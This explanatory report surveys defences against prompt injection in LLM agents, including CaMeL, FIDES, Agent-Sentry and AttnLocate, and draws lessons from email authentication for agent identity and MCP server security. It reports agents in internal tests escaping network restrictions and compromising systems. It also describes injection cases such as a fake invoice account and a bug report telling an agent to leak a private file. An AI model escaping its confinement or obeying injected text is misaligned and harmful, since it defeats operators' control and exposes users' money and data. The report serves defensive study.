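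## How can an agent use a stranger's content without obeying it?

Suppose a user tells a cooking assistant to order the ingredients for a recipe on a web page. The assistant has to buy what the recipe lists, even though a stranger wrote it. Similarly, the finance employee in the invoice example relies on the supplier's email to determine how much the assistant pays. An agent that ignored every instruction in third-party content could do neither task. In each case, the agent needs to know which part of the decision the user has left to a stranger.

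### What has the user delegated?

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines four conditions that an agent's action must meet to be secure. Two concern delegation. Source authorisation requires the instructions behind an action to come from an authenticated source, such as a logged-in user. Action alignment requires the action to serve the user's task.

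Siu and colleagues count a stranger's text as an indirect prompt injection only if it leads the agent to take an action that no authenticated source asked for and that doesn't serve the task. A recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but the agent may follow it because baking serves the task. If an agent is summarising customers' emails and one email tells it to send out all the customer data, that instruction also comes from an unauthenticated source, and obeying it would not serve the task.

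Siu and colleagues give a harder example, a recipe page that also contains an instruction about which of the user's payment cards to use. Paying by card helps with ordering dinner, so the action is aligned with the task. They still call it a violation, because only the user should decide which card to use.

Their formal rule gives a different answer. It accepts an instruction from source *s* that leads to action *a* if

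*s* is authenticated **or** *H*(*a*) = 1

where *H*(*a*) = 1 means that the action serves the user's task. Siu and colleagues give the card payment a value of 1, so it passes. Their full definition of a secure action also requires *H*(*a*) = 1 separately, which means that the source condition can never block an action by itself. To stop the card payment, the rule would have to ask whether the user left this particular choice to the page.

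Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, come closer to this with a property they call instruction integrity, which requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user explicitly delegates trust to outside content, as in "follow this recipe", that content can authorise actions only within the delegated scope. In this example, the scope plausibly covers the ingredients but not the user's payment card.

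Likewise, the supplier's scope covers the invoice's amount and due date but not approval of the payment. A person can see this easily, but Qu and colleagues give no method for working out the scope of a request written in ordinary language.

Software that enforced either definition directly would also have to identify which text the model had acted on, and the model's output doesn't show this. The systems CaMeL and FIDES avoid the problem by controlling what a model can read before it decides what to do.

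### CaMeL makes the plan before reading the mail

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. One can use tools but never reads third-party content, while the other reads that content but has no tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in CaMeL (2025), which also records where each piece of data came from, known as its provenance. Software outside the models keeps this record, so the wording of an email can't change it.

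*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together. In the invoice example, they would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It searches the mailbox and keeps the emails away from the planning model.
3. A quarantined model with no tools reads each email and extracts the values the program needs.
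4. The interpreter stores each value with labels that record its source and who may read it.
5. Before each payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that decides whether the payment can go ahead.

A simplified version of the program might be:

```
for email in search_mail("invoice", days=7):
    bill = extract(email, ["supplier", "amount", "account"])
    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
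```

The program is written before any model reads the supplier's sentence about approval, so that sentence can't add a step. It might still mislead the quarantined model into returning a wrong value.

The email in the employee's name could get further, because the search would find it and the program might treat it as another bill. The policy would then have to stop the payment, for example by allowing payments only to accounts on the approved list and referring any others to a second member of the finance team.

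This works only if the policy checks the right values. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of a CaMeL-style program that sends a message to an address extracted from an untrusted email. The policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted, and they are, so the message goes out even though the address still has its untrusted label. A policy for payments would need to check the recipient most strictly.

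Some tasks don't suit a plan made in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that splitting the models doesn't solve the problem when the untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. CaMeL could extract a list of ingredients from a recipe page and order each one, but it couldn't carry out whatever steps the page contained, because the planning model would have to read them first.

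### FIDES labels data for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and gives it a secrecy label, which can list the people allowed to read it.

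When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. It is untrusted if either piece is, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it:

readers(*x* and *y* combined) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Policies use these labels to decide whether a tool can run. One basic policy allows an important action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data has influenced neither the choice of action nor its inputs. Another lets the agent send data out only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers.

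FIDES stores an email under a variable name, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the text. If the planning model read even one email, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the email in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes or no is too short to contain an injected instruction, so a policy can let the planning model read the answer and choose its next step.

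The basic payment policy would still block the employee's request, because the amount comes from the supplier. But FIDES labels each input to a tool separately, so the company can write a policy that lets the amount come from the email while requiring the account number to come from its own records.

Costa and colleagues note that a DMARC check could justify labelling a sender's address as trusted. In their tests, they were stricter and treated a field as untrusted everywhere if any of the attacks used it.

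### How many tasks do the limits cost?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, planting injections with 36 different goals. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the injections. FIDES carried out 21 without policy checks and none with them. The zero excludes actions that the policies allowed and attacks that only changed the wording of an answer.

The ordinary agent also carried out no injections once it had the same policy checks, so the checks alone stopped the attacks. Hiding untrusted text mainly helped the agent complete more tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed when there was no attack.

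| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, policy checks cut the completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and made unnecessary tool calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old, so current ones would probably do better.

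A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, though. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to prevent. Costa and colleagues found that most of the failures they inspected were cases where the policies worked as intended.

Estimates of how much usefulness an agent loses under CaMeL differ widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, calls the loss on AgentDojo "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, report a much larger loss. In their tests, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks. It took 26.6 seconds per task, about six times as long as their own system.

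Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal combined AgentDojo with AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose open-ended tasks are hard to plan in advance, and they cite an earlier result in which CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. They were also comparing CaMeL with their own system. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because CaMeL writes programs that are longer than ordinary tool requests.

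### FIDES in a commercial framework

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows FIDES protecting an agent that sorts bug reports on the software site GitHub, where anyone can post a report. One report contains an injected instruction to read a private file and publish its contents. The agent can read the file, but the framework labels the contents private and blocks the tool that posts public comments.

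Developers can set the framework to request human approval when it would otherwise block an action. By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the main model, but developers can turn this off to avoid paying for a second model or to make errors easier to trace.

Microsoft lists several weaknesses. If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats it as trusted and public. In the invoice example, the framework would trust every stranger's email if the mail tool were unlabelled. Labels can also become too strict, because one untrusted item in the main model's context makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it. The approval request also doesn't show the user all the labels behind the decision.

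### Working out which text guided an action

Other researchers let the model read everything and then examine the action it proposes. If software can work out which text led to the action, it can block actions that a stranger had no right to cause. This approach suits existing agents better because nobody has to redesign how the agents plan.

Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry has the model report the source of each tool input. For a payment, the amount might come from a file and the account number from the user's request. The system learns from past runs which combinations of tools and sources are normal. It allows actions that fit these patterns and blocks those that look like past attacks. In unclear cases, it checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, have appeared in legitimate runs and come from a trusted source. If the case is still unclear, another language model compares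 the action with the user's request.

Agent-Sentry can catch attacks that a list of approved recipients would miss. In one example, an attacker wants the agent to email a colleague whom the user sometimes writes to. A list has to allow or block that colleague's address for every task. Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from a tool's output and that the user never asked the agent to email anyone.

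The paper's abstract reports that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections on AgentDojo and AgentDyn and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. For those figures, Sequeira and Iqbal tested the system's rules on the same runs they had used to fit them. On runs they had not used for fitting, the system blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs.

They also tested the system on the two benchmarks after training it only on a larger dataset of their own. The version with a machine-learned classifier blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. One reason was that users in the benchmarks, like the finance employee, often ask the agent to take the account number or the amount from a file, so a legitimate payment gets its details from the same kind of source as an attack.

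The method depends partly on the model's own reports of its sources, which an injection might distort, though Agent-Sentry checks these reports against the original text where it can. Sequeira and Iqbal also acknowledge that the system won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks like a real one but contains the attacker's account number. This is because the language model that handles unclear cases looks for commands or claims of authority in places where they don't belong, and a well-made fake contains neither.

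In *What Guides the Agent?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look inside the model instead of relying on its reports. As a model writes each token, it gives different weights, called attention, to the earlier tokens. Their system, AttnLocate, combines these weights across the model's layers. A small neural network then looks for the passage that guided the tool call, and ordinary software looks up who supplied it. The system raises an alarm if that source has less authority than the action requires.

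On average, AttnLocate detected 93.4% of unauthorised actions and raised false alarms on 6.7% of legitimate ones. On the same kind of test, two programs that scan text for suspicious content had detection rates of 51% to 67% and raised false alarms on 37% to 47% of legitimate actions.

These results come from open-weight models of modest size. For the main tests, Gao and colleagues trained a separate detector for each model and dataset, though a detector trained on one model worked fairly well on others. Detection fell from 97.2% on the shortest inputs to 85.7% on those longer than 2,048 tokens, and a mail assistant's context window may be much longer. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a closed model can't use it without the developer's help.

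If a perfect version of AttnLocate found that the supplier's email had guided a payment, the finding would be correct, because the employee asked the assistant to use that email. But somebody would still have to decide in advance which actions a supplier's text may guide.

### The case for limiting the damage

The NCSC, Britain's cyber security centre, advises developers not to rely on a model to recognise prompt injections. David C, its technical director for platforms research, called language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. The confused deputy in Leong's tests was a legitimate program that signed a stranger's request. Developers can fix this fault in ordinary programs, but David C argues that models may never fully separate instructions from data, because they only predict the next token from all the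 text so far.

Developers should therefore reduce both the chance of an injection and the harm it can do, mainly with ordinary software that restricts the agent's actions. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts and early failures can reveal the attack.

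The guidance includes a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the supplier's email, the assistant could do only what the supplier may do, such as submit a bill. A separate program that hadn't read the email would have to make the payment. This rule can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The ordinary agent with policy checks in the FIDES tests worked under a similar restriction and completed 37.5% of the banking tasks.

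*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that the software around an agent should treat the model as an untrusted component, just as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Ordinary software should check every action against an explicit policy before the agent takes it. The check works the same way whether a bad action comes from an injection, an error or a fault in the model's goals. People can also read, test and tighten the policy without retraining the model. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* similarly advises designers to assume that anything an agent can do for its user, it might also do by mistake or for an attacker.

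One objection is that a capable enough model will find a way around the software that confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents did this during internal tests, with some of the models' own safeguards turned off. The agents got past network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper attributes this to incomplete enforcement, because the restrictions covered direct connections but not requests made through the shared service. That is a fair diagnosis, but the incident also shows how hard it is to close every route in a large system.

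### Who writes the policies?

Limits outside the model work only as well as the policies they enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations. Its developers had mistakenly left one such command off the list of those that needed approval, so an injection could use it to leak secrets even though the approval mechanism worked as designed.

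Policies are harder to write for agents than for ordinary programs. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's job changes with each request, and the request may be vague. "Don't share sensitive data" is a clear enough instruction to an employee, but software can enforce it only if someone specifies which data is sensitive and who may receive it. A language model could translate the user's words into a policy, but nobody has a reliable way to check that the translation is right. Qu and colleagues add that writing a policy for every tool becomes impractical when an agent can install large numbers of tools made by strangers.

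Cautious policies also cause the loss of useful work seen in the FIDES tests. If software labels everything the model writes with every source the model has read, the labels soon cover so many sources that they no longer help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion" and considers it unsolved.

Operators have to weigh these drawbacks knowing that injection attacks have low success rates against the newest models. For an assistant that only drafts text for a person to check, strict limits may do more harm than good. The case for limits is much stronger for payments, where one mistake can be expensive and the policy can be short. The finance department already has a list of approved accounts, and software can check a payment against that list without interpreting anyone's intentions.

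Some errors never reach a policy check, because they affect a judgement instead of an action. Suppose the employee asks which of three suppliers offers the best value. The model has to read all three offers, and one supplier may have filled its offer with praise for itself. Qu and colleagues call the missing protection judgment integrity. If *J*(*q*, *d*) is the agent's decision on question *q* after it reads data *d*, then adding irrelevant text δ should change nothing:

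*J*(*q*, *d* with δ added) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

One assessment gives CaMeL full marks for instruction integrity and for controlling where data goes, but none for judgment integrity. If an assistant compares suppliers' offers and recommends the wrong one, it hasn't called a forbidden tool, so CaMeL's interpreter has nothing to block. CaMeL also can't hide the offers from the model that compares them, because the model needs them as evidence.

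### When the user approves a false invoice

When a policy blocks a payment, the software often asks the user what to do. Suppose an intruder in the supplier's mailbox sends an invoice for $4,000 of goods nobody ordered, with a new account number. The quarantined model extracts the details correctly, and the interpreter labels them as coming from the supplier's email. The policy blocks the payment because the account is new. The finance employee recognises the supplier's name, sees nothing odd about the amount and approves the payment.

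In information-flow control, the approach behind FIDES, this approval is called endorsement. It lets untrusted data count as trusted for a particular purpose, so the stranger's figures now have the employee's authority behind them. The payment meets the source authorisation condition because an authenticated user approved it, and the action alignment condition because it pays an invoice as the employee asked. It also satisfies instruction integrity.

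Better provenance wouldn't have helped, because the record of the content's origin was already correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authentication establishes "origin rather than safety or correctness". The paper also says designers have to plan for human error, since users approve requests they don't understand and administrators write policies that allow too much.

The company needs evidence from a source other than the intruder. Software could look for a matching purchase order and delivery record, and show the employee that neither exists. The operator's rule about new bank details would help only if the second member of the finance team also checked a source other than the email, since a second approval based on the same email would add no evidence.

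## Which lessons of email authentication apply to agents?

Mail operators have spent more than twenty years learning what sender checks can and can't do. Several companies and standards writers now want to build similar checks for agents.

### Who makes the comparison

Amoroso and Garcia-Tobar (2026) make the most direct proposal for applying email authentication to agents. In *Leveraging DMARC in the Context of the Modern AI and MCP-Enabled Enterprise*, a paper hosted by the certificate company DigiCert, they call for "DMARC for agents". (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and services.) Under their proposal, agents would sign their messages, and receivers would check each signature against the domain the agent claims to represent. A policy would then determine what happens to messages that fail. They concede that this wouldn't be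 enough without further controls, such as limits on what each agent may do.

*The Domain Is the Root of Trust* (Dickson, Rodriguez and Trinidad, 2026) describes how DigiCert's own product would work. A company lists its approved agents and their permissions in DNS. When one of those agents contacts another company, a gateway there looks up the list and checks that DigiCert signed the agent's credential, that the credential is still valid, and that the request falls within the listed permissions. If the agent later tries to reach an unapproved domain, the system blocks the DNS lookup and ends the session. This wouldn't stop the false payment in the invoice example, because the assistant would contact the company's usual bank and only the account number would be wrong.

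These proponents have a commercial interest. DigiCert sells certificates, and its product would accept only credentials that DigiCert had signed. Garcia-Tobar founded the DMARC company Valimail and now advises DigiCert. Dickson and colleagues, who work for the market research firm IDC, also write that DMARC "solved domain impersonation". That overstates its effect, because most domain owners don't enforce the standard.

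Ferro (2026), in *ApertoID*, copies email's design more literally, in an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. A supplier that used it might publish this record:

```
_apertoid.supplier.example.  IN TXT  "v=APERTOID1; p=reject"
```

Further records would give the address and public key of each agent that acts for the supplier. *DNSid* (2026), another draft, defends relying on DNS by noting that organisations already use it for email and websites, while a new identity system would need its own names and source of trust.

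In *Email authentication*, published on the site of the email provider Fastmail, Archebelle-Smith argues that existing email checks matter more once AI assistants read the mail. An assistant might act on a message without checking for an extra character in the domain name, which a person might notice.

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), security researchers without a product of this kind to sell, are less hopeful about checks on text. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, they argue that agents have to make decisions from observations they can't trust. Signatures can protect data, they write, but "How do you sign semantics?" A signature can't show that a model has interpreted a message correctly. They don't discuss SPF, DKIM or DMARC, but their objection applies to any attempt to copy those protocols.

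The source vectors in ISE and AIR mark every token, so the claim that no mechanism exists to mark the privileges of tokens is too strong. But a model still has to learn to respect those marks, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

### Check the identity that the decision depends on

DMARC compares the domain that passed SPF or DKIM with the one the reader sees. Agents need a similar comparison wherever software checks one identity and then acts for another, as OpenClaw did when it matched display names.

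*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of mistake in MCP servers, the programs that carry out agents' requests. A server often holds the login for a service such as a mailbox or a bank account. Many servers obtain permission once, store it, and accept later requests without checking who sent them.

Suppose the finance employee connects the payment assistant to the bank through such a server. If another agent can reach the server, its requests will use the permission the employee gave the assistant. The bank will receive a valid login from the server and won't be able to tell the two agents apart.

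Huang and colleagues analysed 6,137 servers and found that 46.4% either lacked authorisation or stored and reused it insecurely. These are software faults, not attacks, and a faulty server that only one program can reach may be at little risk. The faults were also common in popular projects, so developers' inexperience can't fully explain them.

DMARC requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the domain in the From line. This rule applies to agents almost unchanged: a server should tie each permission to the agent or person that obtained it and check the caller on every request.

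### A published policy may not be enforced

Fewer than half of the popular domains with a DMARC record have a policy that requests action on mail that fails the DMARC check, and receivers can ignore that request.

The rules for MCP are similarly permissive. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, explains in detail how servers should check access tokens. But it makes authorisation optional, so a server that lets anyone use its tools can still comply with the standard.

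In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 working MCP servers on the public internet, about 41% of which had no authentication. Most of the unprotected servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, so that share overstates the danger. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, exposed more than 5,000 customer records to anyone who connected.

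Servers that require a login can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. They started with 2,428 OAuth servers but could test only those that let new programs register automatically and had no strict company access controls. The sample may therefore leave out the better-protected servers.

The lesson applies to agents, and it affects how to measure progress. How often receiving services refuse an agent that fails the identity check would be a more useful measure than how many companies publish identity records for their agents. The number of companies publishing records would be a poor measure of safety.

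Progress under Ferro's draft could be as slow as it was for email. The draft advises owners to start with p=none and move towards p=reject once their legitimate agents pass. It also doesn't define a format for its regular summary reports, although email domain owners rely on such reports to find services they have forgotten.

### Intermediaries can destroy proof of origin

Automatic forwarding usually breaks SPF, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks DKIM. Agents also receive text through intermediaries, including the software that condenses old conversations into notes for the agent's memory.

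*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) tested whether these notes preserve the authority of their sources. An agent might store the note "The user lives in Seattle" whether the user said so or an outside document claimed it, but only the user's own statement should allow the agent to update their profile.

The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but the user had made it in only one of them. Seven models then turned the histories into notes, each following seven sets of instructions based mainly on widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave a claim more authority than its source had. The exception avoided the problem only because the model saved none of the unauthorised claims.

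On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority in this way, and 44.3% did in the worst combination. Many of the others were never stored in memory. When Zhan and colleagues gave agents notes that no longer showed their source, the agents took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time.

In a test of the whole process, saving a label with each note cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, and the agent completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without labels. The researchers chose the model for this test because it had followed such labels best in earlier trials, so other models may do worse.

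Summaries can be more dangerous than forwarded mail. When a mailing list breaks a signature, the receiving server gets a failed check. An agent reading a summary gets no such warning because the summary has no signature, and the summary may look more trustworthy than the original because the agent's own software wrote it. Raghavan and Schneier add that a summary of a conversation can preserve an injection. The agent then still has the injected instruction but no record of who gave it.

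A similar loss occurs when agents pass work to each other. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, gives the example of one agent delegating a task to a second, which then calls a tool. It points out that OAuth authenticates the tool call but keeps no record of the delegations that led to it.

This lesson therefore matters more for agents than for email, but the problem is easier to fix when one operator runs everything. The operator can change the software that writes the notes so that it stores each source outside the text, whereas a domain owner can't change the software of a stranger's mailing list.

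### A verified sender can still do harm

Spammers authenticated their own mail from early on. About a year after SPF appeared, *3rd September 2004* (Willison, 2004) linked to a report that more spam than legitimate email was using SPF.

Archebelle-Smith writes that email authentication confirms "domain identity, not intent". The designers of agent identity schemes accept the same limit. Ferro writes that an agent declared by its domain will still pass the check if it behaves maliciously or somebody takes it over.

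With agents, an honest company can also send a false message without anyone stealing its keys. *PCM* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks a payments agent to refund $120 and makes factual claims to justify the refund. The first agent may be acting on a prompt injection, or it may have reported a failed tool call as a success. Its signature would be valid in both cases, because the signature confirms only which agent sent the message.

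*PCM* proposes that each message should carry records from a signed log, so the receiver can check whether the claimed events took place. In the invoice example, such records could prove that a second member of the finance team had approved the new bank details, but not that this person had compared them with anything other than the false invoice.

A sender's reputation will probably also be less useful for agents. Years of good invoices are a reason to trust authenticated mail from supplier.example. But an injection can change how the supplier's agent behaves from one message to the next.

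### Companies may do only what a platform requires

Google and Yahoo accepted p=none from bulk senders, and many domain owners went no further.

There is less evidence that the same thing will happen with agents. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first release of the MCP specification, in November 2024, had no authentication requirements for remote servers. A March 2025 revision introduced OAuth for servers reached over the internet, and later versions added stricter rules about tokens. The researchers suggest that these rapid changes may help explain why security varies so much between servers.

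Older methods also stay in use for compatibility. The July 2026 specification discourages the automatic registration method that many servers rely on, but still allows it for older systems. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 96.6% had flaws in how they handled this method.

But these results don't test the lesson directly, because a technical specification isn't the same as a rule from a company that can refuse service. It is still reasonable to expect that if a large AI platform required only an identity record, many companies would publish one and do nothing more. A platform that wanted more could require certain behaviour, for example by listing only services that reject a token issued to somebody else.

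### Where agents differ from email

The biggest difference from email is that a company can authenticate users' instructions to an assistant in its own product without anyone else's cooperation. As the operator, it controls the login, the message format and the software that checks both, so it can require permanent account numbers or label stored notes. It also has a better incentive than an email domain owner, because its own users benefit from the checks it pays for. Messages between organisations have the same problem as email, since a signature is useful only if the other side checks it.

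Email authentication also gives a definite result. Herr and Levine define a DMARC verdict as either a pass or a fail, with separate results for errors and for domains without a record. The receiver may weigh that verdict against other evidence, but the sender can't change it by writing more persuasively. A model, however, reads a role label together with everything else in the context window, and Ye and colleagues found that the style of the text can outweigh the label. An operator can get a definite result by having ordinary software check the text's source and decide whether to block an action, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

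A domain is also too broad an identity for many decisions an agent makes. The payment assistant needs to know which employee is asking and whether that person may approve new bank details. Ferro states that ApertoID identifies agents but doesn't decide what they may do. DigiCert's design includes permissions, but Dickson and colleagues warn that an overly broad list would defeat the control. Email has already had this problem with SPF records that authorise enormous networks.

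Methods for identifying people don't transfer easily to agents. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that human authentication relies on a person's body, a device they hold or a secret they know, all tied to one individual who can't be copied. An agent has no body to measure, and its operator can run many copies of it.

Some companies avoid the problem by letting an agent log in as its user. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warns that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in the company's logs. If the assistant paid a false invoice under the finance employee's login, an investigator might not be able to tell which of them paid it.

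Finally, an agent may act before anyone looks at the message. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), Schneier and Raghavan write that people have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop when something feels wrong. They argue that current models lack it, and that a fast agent leaves less time for verification.

The comparison may overrate people, since many participants in Hu and Wang's phishing experiment clicked the link despite a warning. But speed does change the consequences of a mistake. A mail provider can put a doubtful message in the spam folder, where it has no effect until somebody opens it, but a company may not be able to recover a payment once its assistant has sent it. The operator can regain some time to catch mistakes by having software hold unusual payments until a person has checked them.

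### Proposals that need many organisations

Several of the proposals would work only if organisations that don't know each other adopted them. The comparisons with email in the last column are inferences.

| Proposal | Who has to take part | Closest email precedent |
|---|---|---|
| DigiCert's DNS scheme | Companies that send agents and the gateways that receive them | DMARC |
| ApertoID | Domain owners, their agents and the services that check them | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
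| Web Bot Auth | Companies that run agents and the websites they visit | DKIM |
| *AIP* | Each agent that passes on a task and the service that carries it out | ARC |
| *PCM* | The sending agent, the keeper of its log and the receiver | None |

None of these sources measures adoption of the proposals, so any forecast is an inference from email's history. That history suggests identity records could spread within a few years if large platforms required them. Enforcement would probably take much longer, because owners would first have to find all their agents and would risk blocking legitimate ones.

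Keeping the records accurate could be harder for agents than for mail servers. Dickson and colleagues expect that a company with dozens of approved agents today could have hundreds within 18 months. Ferro recommends that agents' keys last no more than 90 days, which limits the damage from a stolen key but gives the owner more to maintain.

Email's precedent is least encouraging for chains of delegation. ARC failed across the open internet because receivers couldn't tell which intermediaries to trust. *AIP* aims to let each agent narrow the permissions it passes on, so a dishonest agent in the middle could do less damage than a dishonest mail forwarder. But the final service would still have to decide whose delegations to accept.

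Mail providers had to introduce checks while their users still depended on unauthenticated mail, but a bank or shop that opens a new service for agents can require signatures from the first day. This will become harder as more agents go into use without signatures.

Organisations that already do business together can also start by authenticating messages between themselves, as some partners did with ARC. The finance employee's company could exchange keys with its largest suppliers and accept signed invoices from their agents. Ferro says that ApertoID isn't meant for organisations that already share a system of this kind. Smaller suppliers would probably keep sending invoices by ordinary email, so the company would still need its current checks.
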